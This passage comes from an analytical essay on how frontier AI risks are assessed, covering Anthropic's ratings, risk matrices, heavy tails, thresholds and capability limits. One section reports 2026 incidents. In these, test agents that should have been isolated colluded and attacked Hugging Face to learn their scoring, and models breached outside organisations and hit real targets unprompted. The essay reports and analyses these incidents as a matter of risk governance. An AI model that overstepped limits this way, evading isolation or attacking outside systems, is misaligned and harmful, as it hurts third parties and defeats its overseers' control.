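$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{200{,}000} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \frac{1}{500}.$$

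The range that Anthropic cites for the whole threat, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten such groups. The top of that range is 0.2% a year. Anthropic also says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much harm as Covid-19 did. At 0.2% a year, the expected damage from such a weapon would be at least twice that in the Covid example. Anthropic's models would account for only part of this damage, but a "low" risk here clearly doesn't mean that the expected damage is small.

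### What the agents did in July

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which also investigated, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test would score them.

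On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their cyber safeguards for testing, and that a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asks whether the company can now confirm that there were no other breaches, whether anyone had warned it, and how close one model came to obtaining money.

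A further case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given models internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on their own initiative, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. Anthropic hadn't yet read the transcripts when it published the August rating. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts this case and those at the two companies at level 2 of IST's loss-of-control scale, because the models acted against real systems without specific permission.

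OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

### What an earlier assessment would have had to list

An assessor would have needed to list three things to foresee the breaches at Anthropic. The first is the test environment, as something to protect. It is easy to overlook because customers never use it, but a developer runs its most capable models there with their safeguards off. The second is the outside company that ran the environment, as a path by which the harm could reach other people. An EBIOS team would look for such a company in workshop 3. The third is the model itself, as a source that can cause harm without hostile intent. Such a source is hard to fit into EBIOS.

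Anthropic had covered part of this in February. Its policy from that month lists sabotage by AI systems that aim at it "either deliberately or inadvertently", and its *Sabotage Risk Report* includes innocent mistakes by a model among the possible causes. By August, according to thezvi, the threat model excluded honest mistakes, which would be a step backwards.

The other two entries are harder to find. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic mentions contractors who might get around its usage rules and the need to control outside software that thieves could use to reach the weights, but it doesn't mention a supplier of tests. The eight pathways concern safety research, later models, the company's control over its own models, other large AI developers and governments, so they don't include a break-in at an ordinary organisation during a test. The breaches would probably have been too small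 for the list anyway, and they would have fallen far below OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm".

The test environment was a fairly easy hazard to foresee, although these entries are easy to write in hindsight and no assessor can list every conceivable accident. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses counts its own building among the hazards, and a developer that removes a model's safeguards in order to test it has the same reason to count the test.

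Estimating the likelihood would have been harder. Three breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, a rate most people would dismiss for a single run. The rate in AISI's challenge was one in 12. The comparison suggests that a single likelihood for "an agent attacks an outsider" would have been nearly meaningless without a description of the task and the agent's access. It doesn't show that one set of models was more dangerous than the other, because the tasks and conditions were different.

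### A verdict in words

It is strange that Anthropic raised its rating in August because of events that its own threat model hardly covers, but this is also a good argument for rating risk in words rather than numbers. The breaches didn't fit the eight pathways, the AISI transcripts were still unread, and nobody could say how much either should change a probability. A fixed formula would probably have given the same answer as in February. With a verbal rating, Anthropic could treat the incidents as a sign that it understood its models less well than it had thought, and it adjusted the rating within two weeks of disclosing them.

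Critics can also dispute a written argument in detail, which they couldn't do with a bare "3 out of 5". METR rejected the reasoning on automated research, the LessWrong post singles out the claims about unlisted pathways and deliberate misalignment as unsatisfying, and thezvi goes through all eight claims about misalignment one by one. The report also includes a review by Claude, which raises concerns about whether the company's alignment tests can still be trusted.

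But Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents, or which test result, would change "low" to "medium", so readers can't check what "low" permits. The rating has already stayed "low" after three breaches. It also has no fixed consequence. EBIOS requires somebody to reduce a high risk or explain why not, whereas under Anthropic's policy the planned safeguards depend on what a model can do, not on the rating.

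Anthropic could keep its arguments but give a rough range of likelihoods for each rating, as the CARMA team does, and name two or three events that would make it change that rating. The ranges would be little better than guesses, but they would let readers see whether Anthropic and thezvi disagree about the facts or only about the meaning of "low".

### Misuse and weight theft in the August report

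Anthropic rates misuse risk only for chemical and biological weapons. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on some 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 contractors who were rating models' answers. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no worrying misuse. It also raised its February risk rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low", because it had made the original rating without knowing about the gap.

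The report has no chapter on cyberattacks and doesn't rate their risk, although they affected more of the report than any other subject. Anthropic seems to have left them out because it doesn't consider them severe enough to meet its definition of catastrophic. A report of this kind would therefore omit the criminals in Tarn's study who threaten to close a region's hospitals, however likely they were to succeed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers real attackers. It describes cases in which AI increased the speed, scale and depth of their operations, but doesn't estimate the overall risk.

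Anthropic discusses the theft of model weights in an appendix and treats it as a question of how good its safeguards are. It lists ten protections, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. In the public version, it removed its comments on the weaknesses of six protections without saying which six. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal to grow, because stricter checks on customers make it harder to get the same help without stealing the weights.

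One of those other means is *distillation*, in which an outsider collects many of a model's answers and trains another model on them. The result can have some of the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards, so distillation is a partial substitute for stealing the weights. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that clearly improve the other model at high-risk tasks such as hacking. The company had defences only for Fable 5, and called them "not yet highly robust".

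Theft of the model's weights affects the rating for novel weapons more than any other. That rating concerns groups with money and expertise, which could include states, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its security would stop a sophisticated state attacker. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at about RAND's level 4 once a model can significantly help such groups. If one of them stole the weights, the classifiers wouldn't apply. Anthropic doesn't publish a separate rating for that case, so readers can't tell how much the "low" rating depends on the weights not being stolen.

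## How the methods treat harms with no upper limit

Anthropic rated its risks without saying how bad the worst outcome could be. None of the other seven cases gives a defensible limit either. They differ in their starting points, who is consulted and how much attention weight theft and misuse receive. In the table's third column, "people" refers to the narrow EBIOS sense of "risk source", and "anything" to the broad ISO one.

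| Case | Starting point | Risk source | Severity | Likelihood | Who takes part | Who accepts the risk | Weight theft | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBIOS at ANSSI's vaccine company | What the company must protect | People | Four levels | Levels for an attacker's chance of success | Managers, business teams, technical staff | Management | Theft of research is a close parallel | Hardly arises |
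| EBIOS at Tarn | The same, plus harm to strangers | People, with a workaround for agents | Five levels | The same levels, with all customers rated together | The same, plus outside specialists | Chief executive, or ideally a public authority at the top level | Top severity | Top severity |
| EU Code | What the model can do, and four compulsory risks | Anything | Words or euros | Words or numbers | Company staff, usually with independent evaluators | The company, though the AI Office can intervene | A source of other risks, with security duties | Central to three of the four compulsory risks |
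| CARMA | About 60 aspects of a system and its surroundings | Anything | Six levels | Nine bands | One assessor or a team | No step for this in the workbook | No aspect of its own | A three-part formula |
| SaferAI | Nine types of cyberattack | People | Dollars | Attempts per year and chances of success | Modellers, human experts, simulated experts | Nobody | No estimate | The whole subject |
| Delphi study | 24 categories of risk | Anything | Five levels | Points spread over the levels | 272 experts | Nobody | No category of its own | Mostly within one category |
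| RAND | The weights | People | None | Scores for each route and attacker | 32 experts | Nobody | The whole subject | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Three threats | Anything | "Catastrophic", without a figure | Mostly words | In-house experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An appendix on safeguards | Rated only for chemical and biological weapons |

In the four cases where somebody accepts the risk, that person normally works for the organisation that is taking it.

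### Two very different risks in one cell

The EBIOS studies, the CARMA method and the Delphi study all sort harms into levels, and the top level has no end. Suppose a matrix has a top level for "1,000 deaths or more" and a likelihood band from 1% to 10%. One risk has a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 2% chance of killing 10 million. Both belong in the same cell, but the expected deaths are

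$$0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 50 \qquad 0.02 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 200{,}000.$$

By this measure the second risk is 4,000 times as bad as the first, yet both get the same priority. Adding more levels partly solves this. The CARMA scale would give the two risks different risk levels, 6 and 8, but its top level also has no upper limit.

The open cell also hides improvements. If Tarn, the fictional developer, found a safeguard that cut the second risk from 10 million deaths to 1,000, the risk would stay in the same cell, and a manager who looked only at the matrix might not pay for the safeguard. The colours do seem to influence people's decisions. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge, reports that people tended to favour moving risks from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely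 to show this bias. When members of the public used a coloured matrix to judge which of two risks was numerically worse, they got only 7 of 18 comparisons right.

Risk matrices also have problems unrelated to their top level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more severe harms tend to be less likely, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

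This can happen in a matrix that splits likelihood into two steps at 50% and loss into two steps at €50 million. A risk that is high on only one scale is "medium", and a risk that is low on both is "low". A 60% chance of losing €15 million is therefore medium, with an expected loss of €9 million, while a 40% chance of losing €35 million is low, with an expected loss of €14 million. Both risks lie on a line where likelihood falls by one percentage point for each extra €1 million of loss. Every "medium" risk on that line has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so the matrix ranks all of those pairs wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would rank about half of them correctly.

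The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that in practice, more severe harms are often less frequent. This is probably true of AI risks too, since petty fraud happens every day and nobody has yet used a model to start an epidemic.

Matrices have defenders, though more among practitioners than among mathematicians. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda, but finds them very effective for getting timely results from a well-run workshop. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), itself a critical paper, notes that people praise them most when they have little or no data, as is the case with frontier AI. When an engineer and a lawyer disagree about where a risk belongs on a matrix, the argument may teach them more than the final position. Other formats can start the same discussion, though. *How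 People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices didn't always work better than plain text.

The defence is convincing for using the matrix in a first meeting, but it doesn't justify approving a release based on a cell's colour, particularly in the top row. Writing the range of possible deaths or losses inside each top-row cell would be an easy improvement, so that 1,000 deaths and 10 million don't look alike.

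### Heavy tails and the choice of a cap

Replacing levels with numbers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Some losses have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The usual simple model is the Pareto distribution. If $m$ is the smallest loss that counts, the chance that a loss $X$ exceeds some larger amount $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a.$$

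The exponent $a$ sets how quickly large losses become rare. When $a$ is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. When $a$ is 1.5, it is about a thirtieth as likely. For $a$ above 1, the average loss is

$$\frac{m \cdot a}{a-1},$$

which gives $3m$ for an exponent of 1.5 and $11m$ for 1.1. So a modest change in the exponent nearly quadruples the average. At 1 or below, the average isn't finite. With an exponent of exactly 1, the losses between $m$ and $10m$ add as much to the average as those between $10m$ and $100m$, and so on forever.

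An analyst can always get a finite answer by assuming a cap on the harm. The table uses a cap for disasters that kill at least 1,000 people, and counts anything worse than the cap as equal to it.

| Exponent | Average deaths, cap of 1 million | Average deaths, cap of 1 billion | Average deaths, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,900 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | 6,000 | 8,500 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 7,900 | 14,800 | Not finite |
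| 0.5 | 62,000 | 2 million | Not finite |

The cap hardly affects the result in the top row, but it determines the result in the bottom row. Deaths are capped at about 8 billion, the number of people alive. With an exponent of 0.5, that cap gives an average of about 5.7 million deaths per disaster, but this figure depends entirely on whether the same curve still holds for events that nobody has seen.

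An analyst can't tell from a short record which row applies. With an exponent of 1.1, about 93% of disasters are smaller than the average. The chance that ten in a row are all smaller is about 48%, so an analyst with ten past cases could easily conclude that the average is far lower than it is. There aren't even ten cases of catastrophic misuse of AI, and nobody knows whether the harms would follow a Pareto curve.

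Assessors often cap the harm without justifying the cap, as with the maximum in SaferAI's simulation, the single region in Tarn's hospital scenario and a one-year time frame for stolen weights. These choices may all be reasonable, but assessors should show readers how the total changes when the cap is ten or a hundred times higher.

### Risk thresholds

One proposed remedy is to decide in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries handle risks between two such thresholds with a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company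 to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

For large accidents, regulators often set a limit for each size of disaster and draw the limits as a line on a graph of deaths against frequency. This suits harms with no upper limit because the line can be extended indefinitely, but it has to fall steeply enough to keep the expected death toll finite. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once in a million years, one with 10,000 or more once in ten million years, and so on. That line falls exactly as fast as a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1, which is too slow. A company could stay just below it everywhere and still have an expected death toll that only the size of the world's population kept finite.

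Thresholds have several advantages. A company that sets its limit beforehand can't decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an uncomfortable estimate. A regulator can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability tests might allow very different amounts of harm. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find cheaper safeguards.

The main difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Anthropic estimates the risk from novel weapons at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. If the threshold were 1 in 1,000, the actual risk could be far below or far above it. A strict limit would also reward developers for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor so that nobody can easily skew the overall estimate, but assessors who work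 for the same company may still share the same bias.

Choosing the limit is also hard. One survey found that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The result also depends on which harms and what period the assessment covers. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer that assesses its risks over 12 months may leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

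Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which companies can test more reliably, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to decide releases. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the acceptable level of risk. Setting risk thresholds first seems right, since it makes a company explain why its tests stop at one level rather than another.

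### Stories for underwriters to price

A threshold cannot guard against a disaster that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a procedure for moving events out of the last group.

A public or private agency writes a detailed disaster scenario, with causes, places and times. It sends the scenario to underwriters, who set insurance prices. They estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency adds these figures to its estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and starts on the next scenario.

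The American Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. In one of the AI stories in *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist designs a nerve agent with a model's help and exposes 5,000 people to it on the New York subway.

Suppose underwriters read a story in which a thief sells Tarn's model to several gangs. They put the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year and the loss at €50 billion, which adds €50 million to the expected yearly loss. If an analyst without the procedure had only a 20% chance of thinking of this scenario, she would miss €40 million of that on average. A detailed story can also reassure underwriters, who may find that a frightening outcome requires several unlikely steps. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters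 independent, presumably so that a writer's enthusiasm doesn't affect the price.

An insurer can check its estimate after a hurricane, but no event corrects a bad price for a hypothetical theft. Carpenter and colleagues concede this, and allow for errors that cancel out on average. That is optimistic, because underwriters with similar training may all make the same mistake.

Their mathematics also requires a finite average loss, so it excludes Pareto exponents of 1 or below, where help is most needed. Practical limits can also exclude extreme losses, but less visibly. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers could assume that their workers' compensation losses were limited to medical expenses. That assumption makes sense for an insurance policy, but a study of harm to society would need a different one.

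The procedure would still be worth trying for the stories alone. A good account of how a stolen model gets from a spy to a gang could help Tarn find a missing safeguard, even if the estimate of the damage were ten times too low. The procedure can't cover disasters that nobody imagines, and a team that has worked through a hundred stories may become too confident that it has found them all.

### Limits on capability and access

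If nobody can set an upper limit on a harm, a developer can instead limit the model's test score, as in Tarn's tiers under the EU Code. It can also restrict who uses the model, which tools an agent can reach and how many copies of the weights exist. Each of these measures makes many kinds of disaster less likely, including some that aren't on Tarn's list.

The weakness is in choosing what to limit. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, give the example of an engineered pathogen. A model might help make one because it has practical knowledge of biology, learns new skills very quickly, or plans and delegates work well. A developer that tests only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two abilities.

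Capability limits can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause great harm but neglect how likely that harm is. A dangerous skill matters less if the people who would abuse it can't get access to the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that a limit is harder to justify or adjust once it is no longer tied to a particular harm. Tarn can explain why a limit of 50% is safer than one of 60%, but it can't use the test score to explain why 50% is safe enough.

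A thief who copies a model's weights leaves its filters and account checks behind, but the copy also lacks any knowledge that the model never learned. Leaving out dangerous knowledge is a form of inherently safe design, which safety engineers generally prefer to guards that can fail and warnings that people ignore. Developers can try to achieve it by removing dangerous material from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this may work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering the training data is expensive, makes mistakes and can remove useful material. A thief with the right documents could also train the model on them later, so the protection makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

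### Safety margins

Engineers usually build a bridge several times stronger than it needs to be to carry the heaviest expected lorry. This works because lorries don't vary much in weight. The EU Code also uses safety margins, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often omit them.

A margin works less well when losses have a heavy tail. Suppose a government prepares for a disaster ten times as bad as the worst so far. If losses follow a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1, one in ten of the disasters that break the record will also exceed the margin. With an exponent of 0.5, about one in three will. These proportions are the same however large the record is, so a tenfold margin doesn't become safe as the record grows.

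Tarn's 15-point margin applies to its test score, where the problem is milder because no model can complete more than 100% of attacks. Basing the margin on the previous model's improvement is sensible if the new model and its tools are similar. But the margin would be too small if customers found a way to make hundreds of agents work together, and Tarn can't learn that from the previous model's record. Margins are therefore most useful for measurement errors that a developer has seen before. For harms with no upper limit, they should supplement restrictions on access.

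### The dispute over whether to estimate at all

Collman and his co-authors think that developers should quantify all of this. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superhuman AI, in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI safety frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and the companies have since replaced some of these.

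Collman and colleagues object that the five frameworks list the dangers a company can foresee and implicitly treat all others as negligible. None of the five states how much residual risk is acceptable or includes a plan for estimating it. Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including unknown dangers, along with the reliability of its safeguards and the risk it is willing to accept. Like the CARMA team, they would accept a guess that critics can challenge. Their complaint about missing numbers doesn't depend on their belief that superhuman AI would most likely end in disaster. Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint by publishing numerical ranges for one threat.

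Others worry that such numbers would seem more reliable than they are. In an essay for the Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental controversies urge readers to question the mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they accept that criminals and governments could use it to do terrible damage. Ziosi and colleagues, who are much closer to the field, also worry about misleading numbers, particularly scores that compare different kinds of harm.

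Requiring numbers can also exclude harms that are hard to count. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint that began as a draft written with Anthropic's Fable 5, follows one example through OpenAI's published policies. In 2023 the company tracked persuasion as one of four serious risks. In April 2025 it dropped the category because persuasion didn't fit the policy's new definition of severe harm. The danger probably persisted over the next year, and in May 2026 a similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote in response to new laws.

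Risk modellers reply that a company still has to judge the risk even if it avoids numbers. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down. Suppose a company expects a release to bring society €1 billion in benefits. If it weighs benefits against expected harm, the release makes sense only when the probability of a disaster is below the benefit divided by the damage the disaster would cause.

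| Damage from a disaster | Highest probability that justifies the release |
|---|---|
| €10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| €1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| €100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

The reply is largely right, but it proves less than its supporters may want. Tarn's decision implies that the probability is below some limit only if Tarn decides by comparing costs and benefits, and even then it doesn't reveal Tarn's estimate. A company might instead follow a rule, such as using the best available safeguards or getting the consent of the people affected. If nobody can put a maximum on the damage, the table has no last row, and no probability above zero is low enough to justify the release by this reasoning alone.

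Publishing the break-even probabilities could be a workable compromise. Tarn would have to say whether its evidence can support putting the chance of a €100 trillion disaster below 1 in 100,000, without having to claim that it knows the actual chance. Most evidence about AI can't support a figure that low, and in those cases Tarn would have to give another reason for going ahead, or wait.

### Adding up risks that nobody can compare

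Even good estimates of individual risks wouldn't tell a developer whether to release a model. Ziosi and colleagues list combining them into a total as an open problem, because a model's risks may include deaths, financial losses and rights violations, which have no common unit. Some risks, such as discrimination, are hard to express as estimates at all. Risk managers in other fields sometimes accept a new danger if they have reduced another by at least as much. Tarn could hardly use that rule for an epidemic, since no reduction in fraud would make up for it. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should block a release regardless of everything else.

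Researchers don't agree on how to report the results either. A single risk can lead to harm through many connected scenarios, so one score leaves out most of what the assessors know, while a full account may be too long for anyone to act on. Ziosi and colleagues mention one technique that avoids a single score, *robust decision making*. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, testing each option against many possible futures and looking for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Tarn could compare a full release, a release to vetted customers and a delay in futures where thieves do or don't get the weights. It wouldn't need a probability for each future, but it would still have to choose which futures to include. The method is also largely untested for frontier AI.
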